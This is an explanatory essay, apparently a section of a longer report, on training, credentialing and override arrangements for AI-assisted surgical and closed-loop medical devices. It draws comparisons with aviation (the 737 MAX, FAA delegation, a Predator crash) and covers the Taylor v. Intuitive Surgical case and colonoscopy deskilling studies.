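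At a 2024 U.S. Senate hearing where members of an expert panel discussed their 53 recommendations on Boeing, one senator said parts of the 2020 law were "still playing out". In December 2022, Congress had exempted the remaining MAX models from a deadline for modern crew-alerting systems, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. Congress later extended several of the law's provisions and added yearly training for the Boeing employees and others who do delegated work, according to undated FAA testimony.

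In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years. It later announced that the company could resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new aircraft. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft is fit to fly, so this is a smaller step than letting Boeing approve a new design by itself.

### Whether the arrangement would work in a hospital

The table compares an airliner with a surgical device in the United States.

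| Duty | Airliner | AI-assisted surgical device |
|---|---|---|
| Show that users can notice and correct errors | Manufacturer, to the FAA | Vendor, to the FDA for some devices |
| Set the minimum training | FAA board, with information from the manufacturer | Usually the vendor and the hospital; the FDA for some devices |
| Decide that an individual is qualified | FAA, through the type rating, and the airline, through its checks | Hospital, through credentialing |
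| Have the final say during use | Pilot in command | Surgeon |
| Operate a system beside the person in command | Another qualified pilot from the same airline | Sometimes the vendor's specialist |

Of the duties in aviation, the pilot's final say transfers most easily to hospitals. Ong and colleagues describe the clinician as the "pilot-in-command", while accepting that accountability can't rest with clinicians alone. The other duties depend on conditions that hospitals may not have.

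Airlines fly many aircraft of only a few types. US carriers had about 612 Boeing 737 MAX 8s and 9s in May 2025, according to Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 MAX Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026). A lesson learned on one can help the crews of all the others. Pilots also usually fly one type at a time, so it is practical to train them on it thoroughly. An operating-room nurse may use several robots and dozens of other devices in a month, and couldn't spend days in a simulator for each.

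A hospital could reserve detailed training for the few devices that can seriously hurt someone within seconds, such as a bone-milling robot. The hospital could also buy fewer models, though surgeons might object to losing the one they prefer.

Ong and colleagues point out that airliners have standard designs, while patients differ biologically and make their own decisions. An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. It is harder to define which patients AI software works well for, but a vendor can still say which kinds of patients it tested the software on. If those tests included no knees with metal from earlier surgery, the surgeon should know that before relying on the software's outline of such a knee.

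Regulators issue type ratings, and pilots keep them when they change airlines. The new airline adds its own training and checks, but it doesn't have to decide from scratch what a 737 pilot should know. A hospital credential, by contrast, applies only at the hospital that issued it, and another hospital nearby may require twice as many supervised cases on the same robot.

Local decisions have some advantages because a hospital knows its own staff and patients, but they also make it easier for a vendor's course to become the standard by default. As the 737 MAX showed, a manufacturer that wants quick adoption has a reason to keep the required training short.

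The tests that regulators require also differ. The FDA asks the makers of some devices to test them with representative users, and its guidance suggests at least 15 from each user group. Even if all 15 noticed a fault, as many as 18% of users overall could still miss it, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The MAX showed that even a large test is misleading if it leaves out the alarms that would accompany the fault.

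Aviation's single regulator is probably its greatest advantage. The statute on GovInfo lets the FAA set safety standards for equipment, airlines and crews' working hours. The FAA can therefore change the design, the manual and the training after the same accident, as it did with the 737 MAX. No single US body has such broad powers over a surgical robot.

A single regulator can also make a mistake that affects everyone. The FAA approved both the MAX's design and its training, and missed the problem in both. Dividing these powers among several bodies would not necessarily have helped, since each would have depended on Boeing for information. A hospital that independently tests a robot before first using it might find a problem that the vendor and the FDA missed.

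Aviation also has much better shared records. According to the FAA's testimony, airlines have voluntarily submitted more than 30 million digital flight records to a common safety programme. Analysts can use records of ordinary flights to see how often a problem occurs, which they cannot yet do with the TruDi reports.

### Slow updates and fast ones

Software on an airliner changes slowly. Hoodline describes a software fix for a problem on the 737 MAX that can let smoke into the cockpit. The software would close a valve automatically when part of the engine's safety system activates. The FAA expected to approve the change in the third quarter of 2026, with installation across the fleet by mid-2028.

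That leaves some aircraft without the fix for nearly two more years, but it gives airlines time to tell crews what will change. A vendor can sometimes update a clinical device overnight, so the surgeon may operate in the morning with software that behaves differently from the version used in training.

Most of today's AI-assisted clinical devices keep the version that the regulator reviewed until the vendor releases another one. But US law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance, and the vendor can then make those changes without a new application. Kundu (2021) writes in *How will artificial intelligence change medical training?* that AI systems, unlike ordinary automation, learn continuously from data, which is too broad a description of these devices.

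Copying aviation's pace would delay useful corrections, so hospitals could sort updates by their effect on the user. A change that only fixes a printing error needs no training, but one that moves the edge of the planned cut should come with an explanation and perhaps a practice case. The vendor probably shouldn't classify updates alone, given that Boeing had a commercial reason to treat the MAX as nearly the same as the old aircraft.

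### Closer parallels for vendor staff

Manufacturers' employees do not normally operate systems on airliners in flight, so aviation has no direct model for Stryker's specialist or for the engineer who runs a heart-mapping system. Some jobs on the ground are more similar.

Jet engine manufacturers often receive data from engines in flight and warn the airline's maintenance staff about possible faults. A vendor's monitoring centre does similar work, but a late message from an engine manufacturer usually has smaller consequences. The crew have their own engine instruments and don't rely on the manufacturer to tell them about a fire. A patient who wears a heart monitor may have no other warning of a dangerous rhythm.

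The airline dispatcher is a better model in some ways. For most US airline flights, the dispatcher and captain are jointly responsible for planning the flight and releasing it. The dispatcher then monitors the flight and must give the captain any information needed for its safety. Dispatchers hold an FAA licence and can refuse to release a flight they consider unsafe.

A monitoring technician or a Mako specialist could have a similar power at one specific point. For example, the specialist could be allowed to delay the start of an operation if the robot had failed a check, while the surgeon kept the final say on treatment. But dispatchers work for the airline, and a hospital might reasonably hesitate to give this power to someone whose employer sells the robot, or might want one of its own staff to have it.

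Remotely piloted aircraft offer the closest parallel, because the manufacturer's employees have sometimes operated them for the customer. A relevant accident occurred in April 2006, when US Customs and Border Protection was using a Predator B to patrol the border with Mexico. The pilot worked for the aircraft's manufacturer, General Atomics, under a contract with the agency.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for flying the aircraft and one for its camera. When the pilot's console froze, he moved control to the other one. On that console, a lever that had adjusted the camera now controlled the engine's fuel, and it was set to cut the fuel off. The checklist required him to match the levers on the two consoles before switching, but he did not. The engine stopped, and the aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona, without injuring anyone.

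He made this mode error even though he worked for the company that had designed the controls. The NTSB blamed his failure to follow the checklist and the absence of an instructor, which the agency responsible for the programme had required whenever he flew. The NTSB also cited repeated, unresolved console failures, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the agency's inadequate oversight.

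The agency had hired the manufacturer's staff partly for their expertise, but it still needed enough expertise of its own to supervise them. A hospital that relies on vendor staff has the same problem. Even without understanding the robot as well as its vendor does, the hospital could check that a specialist has completed the required training, record recurring faults and refuse to use the robot until the vendor has fixed them.

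The Predator crash is a limited comparison because it was a single accident 20 years ago and the aircraft had nobody on board. Its pilot was also flying it himself, whereas a Mako specialist works the screens while the surgeon holds the arm. The comparison is closer when a remote representative takes control of a pacemaker programmer, because a manufacturer's employee is then operating the equipment for the customer.

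## Who trains the team and decides that it is competent

The Predator's pilot was supposed to fly only with an instructor, but he was flying without one when the aircraft crashed. Training for clinical devices can break down in a similar way, because different organisations may do the four jobs it requires: writing the training, giving it, certifying that a particular clinician is competent, and checking that the skill lasts.

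The vendor usually writes the training, and its thoroughness depends partly on what the vendor tells the regulator. Machine Design's *What You Should Know About Medical Robotic Systems* (2021), by a design consultant, distinguishes a short orientation session from formal training. Regulators don't count orientation as a safety measure. If the vendor relies on training to control a risk, it must document how it prepares its trainers, whom they have trained and when, and whether those people will need more training later. Because this is much more work, a vendor has a reason to offer only orientation and treat it as sufficient.

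Vendor staff often train the operating team. For example, Stryker's specialist leads a session for hospital staff before the first Mako case. The hospital then credentials the surgeon, meaning it authorizes that individual to use the device.

Responsibility for checking that the skill lasts is the least clear. Ong and colleagues point out that clinicians' diagnostic performance is rarely measured after they pass their specialty exams. One exception is the UK's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade the photographs.

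A surgeon's credential is also little evidence that the rest of the team is competent. Machine Design describes how people in an operating room read each other's posture and expressions, even behind masks. A surgeon who moves to a robot's console loses much of that contact, so the team has to learn to say aloud what its members used to pick up by sight. A nurse who joins a month after the vendor's training session may never have practised this.

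### The operation in Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

An American lawsuit over the da Vinci surgical robot shows what can happen when a hospital certifies a surgeon based on the vendor's minimum training. The surgeon controls the robot continuously, so the case is about learning a complicated device rather than about AI.

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), the Washington Supreme Court described how surgeons qualified to use the da Vinci surgical robot. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, required new users to perform two operations under a proctor, an experienced surgeon who supervises a newcomer. Harrison Medical Center, which had bought the robot, credentialed surgeons after those two operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Expert witnesses said that surgeons did not become confident with da Vinci until they had done 150 to 250 procedures.

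The surgeon in the case had been removing prostates by open surgery for 15 years and had done his two supervised robotic operations. On 9 September 2008 he performed his first robotic operation without a proctor, on Fred Taylor, who had prostate cancer. Taylor's case was not simple, although Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases.

| Intuitive's advice | Taylor's operation |
|---|---|
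| Choose patients with a body mass index below 30 | His was 39 |
| Avoid patients who have had lower abdominal surgery | He had had three such operations |
| Tilt the patient steeply, head down | The surgeon did not, because of Taylor's weight |

During the operation, the surgeon found a tear in the wall of Taylor's rectum. He switched to open surgery, and a colleague repaired the tear. Taylor then suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection. He was left incontinent and could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

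### The dispute over who needed the warning

Taylor sued, and his widow continued the case after he died. The surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled before the trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. Intuitive's expert said that the company taught surgeons to start with thin patients who had no previous abdominal surgery, and that this surgeon had been negligent. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning or instructing the surgeon.

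Taylor's widow appealed because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Melnick (2015), writing for the majority of a divided appeal court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, rejected her argument. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, it was enough that Intuitive had warned the surgeon.

The Washington Supreme Court disagreed and ordered a new trial. State law requires manufacturers to provide warnings "with the product", and the hospital had bought the product. Owens explains that a surgeon stands between the manufacturer and the patient, but not between the manufacturer and the hospital. The hospital needs to know the robot's risks because it has its own duty to patients and must decide which surgeons may use the robot. Owens compares the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual just as its pilots do.

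The court also held that strict liability applied to the warnings, so Taylor's widow would not have to prove that Intuitive had been careless. But it did not find that the warnings were inadequate or that they had caused the injury. Intuitive could still blame the surgeon's negligence at the new trial. The ruling didn't create a duty to train surgeons, because Taylor's widow had dropped that argument.

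Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster expected few other states to follow it. The firm may be right, since the court relied on the wording of a Washington statute.

More surprisingly, the state's hospital association supported Intuitive. It argued that hospitals were not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. Hospitals may also have been wary of a ruling that gave them more information, because a hospital is harder to excuse if it does nothing after a warning.

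### What a credential should cover

A hospital that has the warnings can turn them into credentialing rules. Harrison could have limited a new user's first ten unsupervised operations to patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery. That rule would have excluded Taylor even though the surgeon had completed the required number of cases. A similar rule for an AI-assisted device might require new users to start with patients similar to those on whom the vendor tested the software.

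Counting supervised operations is a weak test by itself. A surgeon who caused a serious complication in one operation out of five, which is far too many, would still have a 64% chance of completing two supervised operations without one, and a 41% chance of completing four. The proctor therefore has to judge how the surgeon works, and the hospital has to keep checking results after the proctor leaves.

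Harrison had a list of 233 robotic operations with notes on complications, which was some of the information it needed to check that skill lasts. The trial judge kept the list from the jury because jurors could not have told whether a complication was minor or serious, or whether the operations were comparable. The hospital's own surgeons could have judged both, and reviewing such a list every year would be a reasonable start on checking that skill lasts.

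### The vendor's expertise and its interest in quick adoption

Intuitive's advice about patients seems to have been sensible, and the surgeon went against it, so the case is a poor argument for taking training away from vendors. A hospital that wrote its own course would know less about the robot than the vendor, and might take years to learn from its own patients what the vendor had already learned from other hospitals.

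Each extra supervised operation a vendor requires delays the day when a surgeon starts using the robot regularly, and a competitor with a shorter course may find it easier to sell its own robot. The gap between two supervised operations and the 150 or more that experts associated with confidence is a good reason to treat the vendor's number as a minimum, even though nobody could supervise 150 operations for every new surgeon.

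A hospital that has just bought an expensive robot also has a stake in the decision, because it wants surgeons to use the robot. Harrison adopted the vendor's minimum although it was free to ask for more.

On balance, the vendor should write the training material about the device and teach people to operate it, while the hospital should set the standard and decide who has met it. The proctor should preferably not depend on the vendor for income. If a small hospital has nobody who knows the robot well enough to judge a colleague, it could ask a surgeon from another hospital. Specialist societies could also agree on a common minimum standard for the riskiest devices, a modest version of a pilot's type rating.

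### What happened to colonoscopy without AI

A credential records that a clinician was competent on a particular date. If the device does part of the work from then on, the clinician may get worse at doing that part alone, which matters when the software fails or is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors still did many examinations without it.

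The researchers used past records to compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while doctors got used to the software. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

| Period | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
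|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

### Why the fall does not prove a loss of skill

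The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, so other changes between the two periods could have affected the result. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many diagnostic examinations as before. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas. This is hard to check because the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of the patients in the main comparison.

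The doctors might also have been working faster, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long bowel inspections took. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' attention may have declined generally, with the software only partly making up for it. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

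Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have become used to the software's help and looked less carefully on days when it was off. In that case, they would need a reminder to concentrate rather than a course. It is also unclear how much harm the fall would do, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

### A larger study that found no lasting decline

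A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

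| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Three of the experienced doctors had a lower rate at the end and three had a higher one.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't directly contradict the Polish result, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced group, a lasting fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland, is still within the margin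 of error.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve for other reasons over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Polish situation is probably more relevant to a hospital, because a robot's planning software is most likely to fail during routine use, when the surgeon has relied on it recently and expects it back soon. The evidence that AI weakens unaided skill is suggestive at best, but it is strong enough to justify checking for this effect.

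### Practising without the device and practising for its failures

Ong and colleagues propose several ways to keep clinicians competent. Clinicians would do a minimum number of cases without AI, and the hospital would use their results as a benchmark for detecting decline. It would also track how often clinicians agree with the AI, since someone who always agrees may have stopped checking its output. In simulations, the AI would sometimes give wrong output so that clinicians could practise questioning and overruling it. Where AI is routine, the hospital would occasionally withdraw it without notice to see whether clinicians could manage without it.

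In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) make a similar proposal for trainees. A trainee would first work out a diagnosis and a plan alone, then see the AI's recommendation and explain what it added and where it might be wrong. Vaishya and Vaish worry that a trainee who always sees the software's plan first will become good at approving plans without learning to make one. Ong and colleagues would consider keeping AI from trainees until the trainees have the basic skills.

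Training and assessing the team would be easier if vendors supplied material on how their devices fail. The vendor of a knee robot could give hospitals 30 real scans on which its software had drawn the bone wrongly, including some with errors that were hard to see. Only the vendor is likely to have that many examples, but it may be reluctant to share them because they would also interest competitors and patients' lawyers.

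These are mostly untested ideas. Ong and colleagues offer no data of their own, and Vaishya and Vaish wrote an editorial rather than a trial report. There is some indirect evidence, and it is mixed:

- **Training people about automation bias.** In Skitka's experiments, this helped students only in part and professional crews not at all. Practice with actual failures may work better than a warning about them, but that needs its own test.
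- **Minimum unaided practice.** The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate without it still fell. If AI was the cause, a quota of unaided cases would not be enough by itself.
- **Measured performance without AI.** Both colonoscopy studies did this with patients, so it is feasible. Neither tested whether measuring people keeps them competent.

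Measuring an individual is also harder than measuring a group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after. A single doctor might take years to do that many. Simulation avoids part of this problem because the hospital can plant as many faults as it likes, so a surgeon could be tested on 40 wrong bone outlines in an afternoon.

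Unannounced breaks from AI raise an ethical problem if they involve real patients, because if the software improves care, some patients would get worse care for the sake of a test. A hospital could instead run the breaks in simulation, or have a colleague look at the AI's output and step in if the clinician misses something important.

### What a software update does to earlier training

An update can make good training out of date. Suppose a robot's software tends to draw the inner edge of the knee slightly too wide, so the vendor teaches surgeons to check there. A new version corrects this fault but makes more mistakes around metal from earlier surgery. The surgeons keep checking the inner edge out of habit and pay no special attention to the metal.

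Machine Design warns vendors against relying on training to change what users have already learned. On that reasoning, the vendor should keep the device's familiar behaviour where it safely can.

An update that makes the software more accurate probably makes patients safer overall, but it can also give the team much less practice at catching the errors that remain. If the old version drew one outline in ten wrongly, a surgeon with 100 cases a year had about ten chances to recognise a mistake, compared with about one if the new version gets one in 100 wrong.

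The FDA can approve future updates to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the vendor describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. This is sensible for software that needs frequent improvement. The FDA can require the plan to include the labelling that users will need as the device changes, but it can't make sure that surgeons have read the labelling before they operate.

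The vendor has to tell the hospital about the update, because only the vendor knows what has changed, and the hospital then has to tell the team, since it alone knows who will be working. *Taylor* supports telling the hospital as well as the surgeon, but it doesn't decide whether the hospital must be told about updates. The court relied on the duty to provide warnings with the product, and the Washington statute deals separately with warnings after manufacture, which go to "product users".

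A written agreement between the vendor and the hospital could fill that gap. The vendor would describe the change and list the old habits that no longer help. Someone at the hospital would delay the update until the team had received any training it needed, unless the old version was dangerous. The vendor's specialist would need the same training and could confirm the software version aloud before the operation.

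The hospital should also record the software version on each credential. After a major update, the hospital can no longer rely on earlier results to judge how well the surgeon works with the software, though results from cases done without it are still valid.

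## Who may overrule the device, and when

Training helps a team recognise a device's mistakes, but someone then has to act on them in time. "Override" covers several actions, and the person authorised to take one of them isn't always the one who can reach the controls.

### Four kinds of override

| Override | Effect | Who can do it in the room | Who can do it from a distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting advice | The device's output goes unused | The clinician who would have acted on it | The physician reading a report, or a vendor technician who corrects a label first |
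| Pausing | The automatic action stops for now, and the device keeps its settings | Anyone who can reach the pause control | Vendor staff, if the connection lets them operate the device |
| Taking manual control | A person sets the dose or guides the tool | A clinician who can do the job by hand | Vendor staff, for settings only, if the clinician hands over |
| Shutting down | The device stops and may lose its settings | Anyone who can reach the switch | Vendor staff, if the device accepts the command |

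A nurse standing next to an emergency stop can press it without having authority over the treatment. The surgeon has that authority but may be unable to change the plan directly, because the screen is outside the sterile area and the vendor's specialist is operating it. The surgeon can then overrule the plan only if the specialist hears the instruction and carries it out correctly.

Remote staff can often change settings but can't deal with the consequences. If an engineer in the German ablation study had shut down the heart-mapping system from home at a bad moment, only the people in the laboratory could have helped the patient.

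A hospital can check these limits before the first case. It could ask the surgeon to pause the device and finish a practice procedure while the specialist stands back and says nothing.

### Whether there is time to step in

An override protects the patient only if it is quick enough:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Closed-loop drug pumps are a good test of this condition because they keep changing the treatment without waiting for approval. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes their three parts. A sensor measures something in the patient's body, software compares the reading with a target, and an actuator, such as a pump, adjusts the treatment.

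Suppose a pump gives a drug that raises blood pressure, and its sensor starts to read too low. The software adds more of the drug, and the patient's real blood pressure climbs. In this invented example, the patient comes to harm after 240 seconds. The drug already in the body keeps working for about 60 seconds after the pump slows, so someone has to act within 180 seconds.

| Step | Anaesthetist notices | Remote monitor notices and telephones |
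|---|---|---|
| Notice the rising dose | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Understand that the sensor may be wrong | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Get someone in the room to answer | – | 35 seconds |
| Explain the problem | – | 25 seconds |
| Anaesthetist checks the patient | – | 30 seconds |
| Decide what to do | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Return the pump to its earlier rate | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
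| Total | 125 seconds | 190 seconds |

The anaesthetist corrects the problem with 55 seconds to spare. The remote monitor spots it sooner, but the correction comes 10 seconds too late because the call, the explanation and the second check take 90 seconds. A permanently open voice line that reduced the wait for an answer to 5 seconds would cut the total to 160 seconds, which is just in time.

If the remote monitor could adjust the pump directly, the total would fall to 100 seconds. That is faster than the anaesthetist, but the monitor would act without having examined the patient, who might really need the extra drug.

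An average can also hide slow responses. If anaesthetists' total times were normally distributed with a mean of 125 seconds and a standard deviation of 40 seconds, about one in 12 would still miss the deadline. A vendor that relies on users to step in therefore needs to measure slow responses as well as typical ones, rather than assume a quick response as Boeing did with MCAS. When a device's instructions tell users to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer submit test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard.

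A closed-loop device can make the first step slower by hiding the patient's decline. If a patient is bleeding internally, the pump may keep the blood pressure normal by steadily raising the dose, so the alarm on the patient monitor stays silent. If the anaesthetist had been adjusting the dose by hand, the alarm would have sounded or the anaesthetist would have noticed the repeated increases. The FDA therefore recommends displaying the current and past dose, with alarms where necessary, and alerting users when a device is close to its safe limits.

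### What should happen when a closed-loop device fails

The main international standard for these devices is IEC 60601-1-10, which IEC (2020) last amended six years ago. It covers several kinds of closed-loop controller, including those that use neural networks. The FDA recommends following the standard, but its own guidance is not binding and leaves manufacturers to discuss most questions about machine learning with the agency.

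Both documents use the term "fallback mode", which the FDA defines as the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal closed-loop operation. The fallback could be a fixed dose, a simpler method of control or a complete stop, depending on the treatment.

The FDA gives the example of a pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump alerts the user and continues at a preset rate, without adjusting it to the patient's condition. The display should show why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, how much drug the patient has received, and the recent history of the vital signs. While the device is in this fallback mode, nothing should prevent the user from taking over safely. The manufacturer should allow for how long users take to react and whether they can reach the necessary controls.

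Switching back to automatic control is risky if the anaesthetist injected some of the drug by hand while the pump was in fallback, because the software may not account for that dose and could give too much. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Someone could easily skip this step in a busy room, so it would be sensible for the anaesthetist to read the amount aloud and for a nurse to check the entry.

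A fallback mode works only for faults that the device detects. In the earlier example, the sensor was still sending a believable number, so the pump stayed in its normal mode. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, a paper on testing devices by computer simulation, similarly explains that clinical staff may recognise a false reading and ignore it, whereas a closed-loop controller accepts it and may change the treatment.

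More sophisticated software doesn't necessarily solve this. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of automated blood-pressure treatment, warns about combining a complex controller with a poor signal. A hospital that can measure a patient's blood pressure only intermittently might be safer with a simpler pump.

Remote monitoring needs a fallback too, because an anaesthetist may be counting on a warning that never arrives. Har-El's *Subclause 6.11.2.2*, an annotated copy of the reasoning behind the international alarm standard, covers people who rely on remote alarms for treatment decisions. The alarm system must detect whether the remote system received each alarm and warn the user if it did not. The same principle would help with telephone calls. If the monitoring centre loses its connection, staff in the room should get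 an immediate warning that nobody outside is watching.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A patient whose blood pressure depends on a drug can deteriorate within minutes if the pump stops. The anaesthetist in the example therefore returned the pump to its earlier rate instead of switching it off.

The safest response for an insulin pump depends on what has gone wrong. In the trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, a pump that loses its glucose reading returns to a preset insulin rate within 30 minutes, which limits the risk of giving too little or too much insulin. But if the reading is 4.3 mmol/L or lower, or is falling rapidly, the system suspends insulin because more could push glucose dangerously low.

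A later protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, applies the same 30-minute limit if the smartphone running the system is out of range or stops working. It also provides a 24-hour telephone helpline. A 30-minute wait may be acceptable for insulin, but the patient in the blood-pressure example could not wait nearly that long.

Some fallbacks also need extra work from staff. In *Feasibility of automated insulin delivery guided by continuous glucose monitoring*, a trial with 20 premature babies, the longest loss of the sensor's signal during closed-loop treatment was 3.5 hours. The software used hourly blood glucose measurements instead. *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* describes the same fallback for critically ill adults. It worked in these trials,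 but a ward that bought the device to save nurses' time would still need enough nurses to take those measurements when the sensor failed.

Surgical robots are usually easier to stop safely. A surgeon can often hold a bone mill still for a minute while someone checks the plan. But an hour's delay keeps the patient under anaesthetic with an open wound, and the team may have to finish by hand.

### Handing over control aloud

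Pilots use a spoken exchange so that both know who is flying. In the three-part version common in US flight training, the pilot giving up the aircraft says that the other has the controls. The other pilot replies, "I have the flight controls," and takes them. The first pilot then confirms this, usually after looking to make sure. The exchange takes a few seconds and prevents situations where nobody is flying or both pilots are.

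The surgeon and the vendor's specialist control different parts of the same device, so when they use the exchange in an operating room, they should name the part they are handing over. "You have control" would be ambiguous if the surgeon kept the robotic arm and the specialist took the screen.

To change the plan during a knee replacement, the surgeon could stop cutting and say, "Arm stopped, you have the plan." The specialist would repeat this, enter the new value and read it aloud from the screen. The surgeon would check the value and say, "I have the plan," before cutting again. The specialist would never take control of the arm, and would change the plan only on the surgeon's instruction.

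This would catch a misheard number and stop the specialist from changing the boundary of a cut while the surgeon was making it, but it would not catch a wrong bone outline that both believed was right.

The exchange is even more important in remote sessions, because the clinician can't see the representative's hands. If a clinician takes back control of BIOTRONIK's pacemaker programmer while a representative is changing a setting, the representative should know. The clinician and representative also need to agree on what to do if the connection drops after the representative has accepted control. The simplest answer is to return control to the clinician, who reads the current settings before touching anything.

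The device can also change who is in control, for example when it detects a fault and leaves the dose to the anaesthetist. The FDA recommends that when an automated mode is ending, the display should give users the patient and device information they need to take over. Someone in the room should still say aloud that they have taken over, because an alarm can sound while everyone assumes a colleague is dealing with it.

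### Stepping down when the automation is confusing

Ong and colleagues describe another rule, which requires pilots to understand what the automation is doing at all times. When they no longer do, they reduce the level of automation step by step or switch it off, and fly manually until they understand the situation again. Ong and colleagues compare this with closed-loop anaesthesia, where a clinician has to know the system's limits and when to switch to manual control.

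The blood-pressure pump could step down first to a fixed rate, then to dosing by hand. A surgeon using a bone-cutting robot might switch from automatic cutting to guiding the tool within the robot's boundary, and then to ordinary instruments.

The rule is appealing because it lets the clinician act before working out what is wrong. In the worked example, the anaesthetist took 40 seconds to understand that the sensor might be faulty. An anaesthetist who switched to the earlier fixed rate as soon as the rising dose seemed odd would finish in about 85 seconds, including the same 15 seconds to decide, and could investigate afterwards.

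A lower level of automation may still depend on the part that has failed. If the software has drawn the bone wrongly, automatic cutting and the boundary for hand-guided cutting will probably both be wrong. The surgeon may feel more in control when guiding the tool by hand, even though the robot is still limiting its movement according to the same bad plan. The surgeon should switch to a method that doesn't use the suspect information, which here means using ordinary instruments and looking directly at the bone.

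The specialist's position at the screen can also cause delay. If the surgeon has to ask for each change of mode, a quick step down requires a conversation, possibly with someone who thinks the device is working properly. The surgeon should have a control within reach that at least pauses the robot, and the specialist should carry out a request for less automation before discussing it. Both also need to know the sequence in advance, since a surgeon who hasn't practised with the ordinary instruments may hesitate to use them.

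### The clinician always decides

Even with a clear handover, the specialist and the surgeon may disagree about whether to continue. The usual rule is that the clinician decides, as in the American College of Surgeons' statement on representatives.

*The Bot is Up!* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026) proposes the same rule for AI-assisted surgical robots. The surgeon could override or stop the robot at any time and would remain ultimately accountable for the operation. The paper is an ethical proposal and does not test how well the rule works. Bramstedt works for the drug and diagnostics company Roche, and Jones is a paid member of its ethics advisory group.

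The rule works best when the disagreement depends on the patient's condition. A remote monitor might see the dose of a blood-pressure drug double and urge the anaesthetist to reduce it. But if the surgeon has just released a clamp on a major artery, the anaesthetist knows the patient may need the extra drug for a few minutes.

Giving the clinician the final say fails when the clinician is confidently wrong about the device. Suppose the vendor's specialist sees that a tracking marker has shifted on the bone, so the robot's position is no longer accurate. If the surgeon disagrees and keeps cutting, the specialist can only repeat the warning.

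The rule also depends on the clinician paying attention. In one fictional case that Jones and Bramstedt discuss, a highly automated robot misses a treatable tumour while the surgeon isn't supervising it, and the patient learns of the tumour six months later. Jones and Bramstedt suggest that developers give a robot a way to alert the surgeon when it is uncertain. An alert would help if the robot had detected something unusual, but in this case it had detected nothing.

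### Anyone may stop, but only the clinician may resume

Under a second rule, the specialist could pause the robot when the tracking marker moved, and the surgeon would check the marker before deciding whether to continue. If the specialist was wrong, the pause would delay the operation by perhaps 30 seconds. The surgeon would still decide how to treat the patient, but couldn't ignore the warning.

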